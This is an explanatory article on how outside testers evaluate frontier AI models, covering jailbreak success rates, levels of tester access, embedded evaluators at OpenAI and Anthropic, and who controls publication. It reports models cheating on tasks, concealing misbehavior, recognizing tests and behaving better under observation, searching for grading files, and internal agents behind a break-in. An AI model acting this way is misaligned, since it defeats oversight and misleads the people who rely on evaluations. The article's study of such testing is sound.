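An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. Suppose one testing firm counts every attempt separately and reports a rate of 2.5% for a chatbot. Another makes 20 attempts at each request, counts a success if any of them works, and reports 40%. If the attempts are independent, a 2.5% chance per attempt becomes about 40% over 20 attempts, so the two firms may have found the same thing.

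Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, are based on comparisons between unlike things or on measurements that don't capture what they were meant to measure.

Results also depend on the form of the attack. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested a group of commercial models for Cisco, first with single messages and then with conversations of several turns. The models ranked in a different order under each method. Cisco sells security products, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain the change in order. A company that wanted to look good could choose whichever method ranked its model higher.

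The same test results can produce very different scores depending on how evaluators count cheating. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the tasks, measured in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

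A plain success rate also counts a jailbreak that produces one mildly harmful answer the same as one that defeats every safeguard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the proposal to the severity ratings that security engineers give ordinary software flaws.

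In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers got such help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage, since almost anyone planning such an attack could afford $300.

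Developers can also get a low attack success rate by making a model refuse nearly everything, so the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also measures whether models still answer harmless requests.

### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan, the company that runs jailbreaking contests, avoids some of these problems in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It runs its own tests on each new model and keeps the questions private, so that developers can't train on them. It has tested 54 models for how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The three newest results in November 2026 were:

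| Model | Chance that one chemical attack works | Chance that one biological attack works | Chance that at least one of 50 chemical attacks works, if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from Gray Swan's figures. Each attempt against Gemini 4 Neon succeeds 5.7% of the time, so if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in 50 attempts, or about an afternoon's work, is 1 − 0.943^50, or about 95%.

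But the attempts aren't independent. Suppose 57 out of 1,000 attacks always work on Neon and the other 943 always fail. The success rate is 5.7%, and an attacker who knows only one method would still have a 5.7% chance of success after 50 attempts, because repeating an attack wouldn't change the result. For most attackers, the true chance after 50 attempts is probably between 5.7% and 95%.

Gray Swan's November contest shows that real attempts are far from independent. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, but only about a quarter of participants ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill must explain much of the difference.

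Skilled attackers can also do better than the calculation predicts, because it assumes that attempts are independent, while attackers learn from each refusal. The tracker is therefore good evidence that Astra resists these particular attacks better than Neon does, but a poor guide to how likely a determined chemist would be to succeed, particularly since a developer might ban her account before the fiftieth attempt.

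### What outsiders can see

Most outside testers get black-box access, which means they can send requests to a model and read its answers but can't look inside it. Even with a helpful-only version, a toxicologist who gets a useless poison recipe can't be sure whether the model was unable to give a better one or withheld it.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarizes a joint paper of the same name, in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for giving testers more than black-box access. Testers who can look inside a model may learn why it gave an answer, and so may be able to predict how it will respond to a different question.

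Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

| Access | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
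| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | A substantial amount | A model much more capable than the last |
| White-box | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Nearly everything relevant | A leap in ability, or a release that depends on the test results |

Grey-box access can help with rare failures. Suppose a tester thinks the chatbot would write a particular recipe once in a million answers. If she can see the probability the chatbot assigns to each word, she can calculate the chance of that exact text without asking a million times. She still has to think of the recipe first, and the chatbot might word it differently.

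With white-box access, testers could train the model on chemistry problems to see whether this brings out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The testers who examined GPT-4 in 2022 could not do this. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which red teaming was more effective with access to a model's internal state than with requests alone.

Developers have begun to give testers more than the minimum. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final version, a second version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the software and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. That is more than an ordinary chat window provides, but the list doesn't include access to the model's internals.

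The European Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. It offers "best practice", the "state of the art" and "more innovative" processes as possible standards. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information corresponds to "best practice". If regulators agree, a signatory could meet this requirement by giving evaluators roughly the access that researchers have criticized since 2024.

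### How long outsiders get

By April 2025, OpenAI was giving some testers only a few days, according to the Financial Times. Outside experts had spent months on GPT-4. Anthropic also allowed little time for tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had for less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The same researchers note that some recent evaluations have lasted longer, but they find that outsiders still usually get days instead of weeks. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* likewise concludes that METR, Apollo and the US government's CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

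People need time to work out what to ask, notice odd results, fix the test and run it again, even though a computer can send a million questions in a day. If Anthropic had ended its week-long public challenge two days early, it would have missed every entrant who got through all eight questions.

Hurried testers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example by mistaking a scoring error for a new ability. This gives a developer that worries about bad publicity some reason to allow more time. But every extra week may delay the release and takes up the time of the staff who help the testers.

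### Models that outsiders never test

Outside testers often see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. This made sense when the main worry was what customers might do with it. But developers now use their most capable models for their own research, sometimes long before customers get them, and a model that can break into computers could do so during that period.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example. OpenAI reported that an internal research prototype, which it never intended to release, was mainly responsible. A rule requiring outsiders to test every model for months before release would not have covered the prototype.

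Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper kind of testing itself. The conclusion is also slightly too strong. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, and METR had tested Sol in June and reported that it cheated and concealed misbehavior. Ordinary testing could not produce such a warning about the prototype, which ran the other 95% of the agents.

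Apollo also points out that the danger from a model depends on the procedures around it. If an agent tried to copy itself to another computer, its success would depend on what the company lets it access and whether anyone is watching. An outsider with an API can't test either of these conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an early attempt to assess this sort of risk, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

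One partial solution is to test more often. The British institute, UK AISI, has suggested testing when a model in training overtakes the best existing ones, when outsiders find a new way to improve an existing model's performance, and when a developer adds a tool such as web search. A new tool matters because a chatbot that couldn't produce a poison recipe from its training alone might find one on the web.

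### Models that recognize a test

Giving testers more time and more versions of a model won't help much if the model behaves well only because it knows someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

Suppose an AI agent sabotages 5% of the tasks that it believes are real. It recognizes nine out of ten tests and sabotages none of those. In 1,000 tests, it mistakes 100 for real tasks and sabotages about five of them. The testers would report a sabotage rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate the company will see in ordinary use.

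Finding no sabotage is also weaker evidence if the agent can recognize tests. After 1,000 tests without sabotage, the 3/n bound on the sabotage rate would be 0.3%. But if only 100 of those tests fooled the agent, the bound should be 3%, and the testers don't know which 100 those were. If the agent recognized every test, they would have learned nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

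Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has described how quickly models' awareness of being tested can grow. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported signs of it in 1% to 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the experimental models searched for the file containing the grading program. They weren't products, so the 20.6% figure may not apply to anything the public uses. More worryingly, covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. At least some of the good behavior therefore depended on the models' belief that someone was grading them.

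System cards from 2026 show the same problem in released models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote less often than its predecessor that it might be in a test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's warning that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. He expects written signs of awareness to peak once models are capable enough to detect a test, then fall as they become capable enough to avoid revealing it. If he is right, a falling count could mean that models are getting better at hiding their awareness.

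Apollo received versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to the system card passage that Ivanov quotes, Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model was aware of being tested. To its credit, Anthropic published this. The test still used some of the little time outsiders had and produced no real conclusion.

The British institute tries to measure the problem directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models sabotaged safety research. They separately examined how inclined the models were to distinguish a test from real use and how well they could. Both matter because a model that never mentions tests might still recognize one.

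Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) want testers to treat the model as a possible opponent. They recommend using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to check whether good behavior in a test is evidence of good behavior later. A model with the goal of being released might behave well in the test whether or not it would behave well afterward.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model is doing this, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

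Much of what researchers know about models that hide their abilities comes from reading the models' written reasoning. IAPS warns that competition could push developers toward designs that no longer reason in words people can read. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a reason to give outsiders white-box access, which would let them look for signs of this recognition that the model doesn't write down.

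Some test results hold even if the model detects that it is being tested. If a chatbot gives a tester a working poison recipe, it can produce one and its safeguards have failed. Detection is the biggest problem for tests of whether a model behaves well when nobody is checking, and those tests matter most for agents working unsupervised inside a company.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work. In a later paper, Charnock and colleagues compare this to inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Embedded evaluators could examine models the company never plans to release. They could also read records of what the company's AI agents did during real work, so they wouldn't need to fool a model with a realistic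 test.

In the first such assessment, in March 2026, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered questions and commented on his work. This exercise and a similar three-week one at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, both revealed weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about.

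In this test, one person examined a subset of Anthropic's systems for less than a month, and the company could have changed any of them after he left.

The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices on 29 July for what they expected to be two days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the limits on what they could do:

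- **Questions.** They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. One of the seven was OpenAI's idea. The effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them were out of scope.
- **Dates.** OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators didn't examine what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after that.
- **The main model.** They could not send it any requests. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
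- **Data.** They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask for records, though the company supplied more on several occasions.

OpenAI twice invited them back, for a total of six days, and the extra time mattered. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions. By the end, they had about 1,300 and had substantially revised their report. Until the third visit, they thought a word the agents kept using referred to a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

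The investigators could not have read every transcript themselves. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if the average were only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents made mistakes, including one that left out a large amount of data and went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

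The investigators still learned far more than they could have through an API. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' unedited reasoning. But they had to ask for each set of records during their visit, so calling their access "employee-like" overstates it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a much larger role for evaluators, who would stay at the company permanently. They would have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and the company would grant their other requests unless it gave a specific reason to refuse. They would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it lets those agents do and whether its models are aligned. The researchers prefer permanent evaluators to occasional visits because a company's models and systems change so fast. Permanent evaluators could also investigate an accident without first negotiating two days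 of access.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both committed their companies to embedded evaluators in September 2026. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for companies to admit several organizations with different expertise and to let them describe the access they get. Those descriptions would help outsiders judge a report that found no problems, since such a report is much more informative if the evaluator saw everything than if they saw a single system.

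In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. Under one, six Apollo staff will spend four months studying OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use, with "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Six people working for four months is still about 24 person-months, compared with less than one for Rein's exercise at Anthropic.

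More access won't help if there are too few evaluators to use it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A tester who can train a model further and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and a criminal could use the same knowledge. A helpful-only model would not refuse a dishonest evaluator's harmful requests. Even the output probabilities that grey-box access provides can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators also work for several companies and might unintentionally pass ideas from one developer to another.

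Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably worry about further attacks when deciding whether to send METR an unreleased model.

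Security concerns are partly an argument for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices on its computers, so the model never has to leave. The developer can vet and supervise the evaluators, control what they take home, and make them wait before they join a competitor. It can't do most of this when evaluators log in remotely. But evaluators in the building may see or overhear secrets unrelated to their work.

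Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine ways to give remote evaluators secure access that goes beyond black-box access. One tool is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where evaluators can run a test without seeing the model. Such tools are still awkward to use and slow for very large computations.

Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them well, which makes the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that any arrangement should protect both sides' secrets. This is harder when evaluators work in the developer's offices and on its computers.

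Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review sensitive details of a model's training and report only the conclusion. It accepts that developers understand their own training far better than an outsider could. But an evaluator that worked with several developers could specialize in detecting deceptive models, a skill companies don't need in order to sell chatbots.

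The demands on staff time are harder to avoid. Staff have to set up accounts, find records and answer questions, and those who can do this often have the most urgent work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a full-time liaison, which would make the routine parts easier. These measures would not have helped much at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the researchers who could explain the break-in to METR were still trying to understand it themselves.

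## Who pays the testers and who controls publication

A developer that invites outside testers chooses who they are, and it can influence their report so that readers get the wrong impression even if every result is correct. For example, an AI company that wants a toxicologist to test its chatbot for poison recipes can pick one who has never embarrassed a client, pay her well, limit her to poisons that its filter already blocks, have her sign a confidentiality agreement, ask for changes to her draft and decide afterward whether to hire her again.

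The prospect of future contracts may influence testers more than their current fee. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company never makes payment depend on the results of a test. But if a toxicologist testing its models hopes for another $200,000 in work from the company, and expects a harsh report to cut her chance of getting it from 80% to 50%, writing that report would cost her $60,000 on average, even if nobody threatened her.

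Contractors, nonprofits and governments don't all face the same pressures:

| What the developer controls | Paid contractors | Nonprofit evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes, where testing is voluntary |
| Money | Fees | Fees or free computing, which some decline | Little, since taxpayers fund them |
| Scope | Developer usually decides | The two sides negotiate | Institute designs its tests, but needs the developer to share the model |
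| Publication | Developer may keep the whole report | Developer can often review drafts and remove confidential details | Depends on the agreement, and classified findings stay secret |
| Renewal | Next contract | Access to the next model | Access to the next model |

Government institutes are the hardest to influence with money, but developers can still deny them access. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing in September 2026, the institute had no power to require access.

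Most of these controls also have legitimate uses. A developer needs to know that a tester is competent and won't leak the model, and testers with three weeks may be able to give a useful answer to a narrow question but not to a broad one. Restrictions alone are poor evidence of bad faith. Readers still need to know what the restrictions were, and until recently they often couldn't find out.

### What testers signed in 2025

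In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, though some decline.

One excerpt treats the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, along with anything the tester discovers by using it. The definition covers individual snapshots of a model, so if the toxicologist got a poison recipe from an early checkpoint, her finding could remain confidential even after OpenAI released a later version. The terms of the contract were also confidential, so she couldn't freely explain why her report was so thin.

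A second excerpt is less restrictive: confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish noncommercial work on released versions without OpenAI's written approval. Under these terms, someone testing the public product has much more freedom to publish than someone testing it a month before launch, when the findings could still affect the release.

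OpenAI has approved some publications, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it delayed or cut, or how many went unwritten because testers expected a refusal.

Other developers have kept similar control. For its 2026 risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Companies may share more information when they know they can keep it private, so METR probably learned more this way than it could have by insisting on full publication. But readers had to take METR's word that the omissions didn't change the conclusions.

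### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced a more ambitious arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Four organizations agreed to work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Organization | Length and staff | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
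| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, some training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Two assessments planned, the second only preliminarily agreed | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitors meant to catch misbehavior | For the first assessment, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
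| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their unedited reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and debug it | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

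Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, its term for a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it aligned or under control. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests and red teaming don't provoke it, that models haven't tried it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Separating these claims is sensible because if the first three held up but the fourth failed, the lack of observed subversion would be much less reassuring, since OpenAI might have missed the attempts.

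METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. OpenAI selected the training run, but Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that METR will set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Any it finds would be direct evidence that those tests and monitors need work.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's evaluations. For example, OpenAI's test for deception might catch a model that lies about having finished a task but miss one that leaves out an inconvenient result. A low score would then be accurate but misleading. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the same models to look for such gaps, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

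Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's arrangement is closer to contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is less in need of OpenAI's money, but a company that has discussed a sale to OpenAI is an awkward choice to judge it. Because Goodfire's job is mostly to help OpenAI, the conflict matters less than it would for METR or Apollo.

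The payment terms are clearest in Transluce's case. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organization nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and desks. Few nonprofits could easily replace that free computing. METR's team used about $400,000 worth to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that controls the computing budget can also limit how thoroughly testers probe a model, even if it never discusses their conclusions.

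### What the testers may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both organizations can tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

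Confidential information will sometimes be hard to separate from unfavorable findings. Suppose Apollo finds that a reward taught a model to hide its mistakes. The design of that reward may be both a genuine trade secret and the most embarrassing fact in the report. Apollo could still publish its conclusion without describing the reward, but other researchers couldn't check the conclusion or warn their own companies about the same reward.

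Transluce also accepted a stricter limit, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found signs of trouble in a model like the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could report them to OpenAI but not to the public. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of the company's executives.

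Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found. If the records were inconclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

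There is a good case for such a rule, because engineers misremember things and may speak less freely if any casual remark could end up in a report. But the rule also lets the company withhold confirmation of the facts that are hardest to document, which are often the reason for talking to staff. If it did, readers would learn that Apollo wanted to report something, but not what.

The pilots' biggest improvement over the 2025 contracts is that the testers can describe their own restrictions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but readers will now know about the refusal. If Transluce asks for the transcripts of ten suspicious conversations and gets two, readers can give a favorable report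 less weight.

But disputes stay within OpenAI's structure. Transluce would take a disagreement to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee may well be fair, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. An outside arbitrator would be more convincing, especially in a dispute about whether a fact is secret or just embarrassing.

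OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before testers publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was one of the principles in a September document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, because publishing it early could help criminals. There is less reason to delay a finding such as "OpenAI's tests miss a common kind of deception", since it would be of little use to an attacker and customers might want to know at once.

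### What Sam Altman had promised

On 12 September 2026 Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. The pilots fall short of that standard, and Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the assessors' access very narrow and said only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. A worried engineer would probably hesitate to approach Apollo on those terms.

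The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack, where its employees message one another. Von Arx argued that people inside a company help outsiders find their own blind spots. An assessor who doesn't know a problem exists can't ask for the documents about it, and one way employees learn about problems is through idle reading.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. A company that has just had serious security failures also has reason not to let four outside organizations read everything its staff write.

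These are decent reasons for starting small, but they would be more persuasive if Altman hadn't promised more two months earlier. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He fears that the company is retreating from that pledge, though he approves of the organizations it picked. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted less in November. It may have judged that accepting limited access was the best way to get more later.

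Charnock and colleagues offer a more detailed standard than Altman's phrase. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Apollo's two reports from four months of work would meet the reporting condition while the pilot lasts, and Transluce has a way to escalate concerns. None of this work is continuous yet, and OpenAI could decline to renew any of the pilots after an unwelcome report.

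### The three dismissed researchers

The restrictions on talking to staff came a few weeks after a dispute about such conversations. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company said its own investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave few details and didn't publicly connect the dismissals with METR.

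Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Of the three people dismissed, only Korbak says he was given this reason, and he denies doing anything improper. The widespread idea that OpenAI dismissed all three for leaking to METR therefore goes further than either side's account.

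The other two cases were different. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. They said Balesni had been discussing industry-wide commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, with what he understood to be support from senior people, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. When she accidentally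 opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also said it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

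Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private information, and employees who lost their jobs benefit from the most sympathetic explanation. But OpenAI's account is too vague to test, while the researchers made specific claims that OpenAI could have contradicted.

The employees who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four organizations it announced in November. It did restrict contact between assessors and staff, but it might have done so even without the dismissals, because of the summer's security failures. Korbak and colleagues had also asked for clearer rules, because without them employees would have to guess what they were allowed to say.

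The dismissals may affect testing even if OpenAI was right about all three. An engineer who helps an outside evaluator now knows that METR's main contact lost his job and says his contact with METR was the reason. She may answer only what the evaluator asks and not mention problems the evaluator didn't know to ask about, and no rule on redaction would reveal that omission.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. She is right about most of what happens inside a company, but the claim is slightly too strong, because California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the British institute discovered some of the agents' misbehavior during its own tests.

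### Shared staff and shared funders

Another objection is that evaluators and the companies they test draw on the same small pool of people. An evaluator who may later want a job at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism of it. The three dismissed researchers show the overlap: Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic.

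Earlier collaboration can create a subtler conflict. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Its experience makes it one of the few organizations able to do this, but could also make it slow to notice a flaw in methods it helped develop or has already examined.

Nonprofits that refuse companies' money still depend on other funders, and a few foundations pay for much of the field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and later funded Redwood Research, one of whose researchers joined METR's investigation at OpenAI. Evaluators that depend on the same foundation may also share its assumptions about which dangers matter, in which case agreement among their reports would be weaker evidence than it appears.

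This doesn't necessarily make evaluators too lenient with developers. Many people joined the field because they think AI could be catastrophic, and their funders often agree, so they might exaggerate a danger as easily as play it down. Evaluators hired by developers don't always become less critical, either. Balesni and Wang came from external testing organizations, and both went on to urge OpenAI to give outsiders more access.

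Evaluators mostly answer the charge with disclosure. Transluce publishes an independence and transparency policy. It will also document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. OpenAI's rules for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. These measures help readers judge a report, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. The Forum also calls for companies to admit several organizations, which is a better remedy as long as those organizations don't all have the same funders and former colleagues.

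Evaluators can also point to their published work as evidence of their independence. METR said publicly that Anthropic's risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, even though METR still depended on Anthropic for access. One critical report is better evidence than a policy, though it can't prove that an organization is always independent.

### Testers nobody invited

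Some testers avoid nearly all of these pressures by working without an invitation. A researcher who attacks a public chatbot from an ordinary account chooses her own question, takes no fee from the company, signs no confidentiality agreement, and can publish without the company's approval. But she sees only the public product, and the company can close her account or threaten to sue.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor under which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. Both protections are needed because a promise not to sue wouldn't help someone who can no longer log in. Having a university or nonprofit vouch for researchers would also keep a company from admitting only friendly ones.

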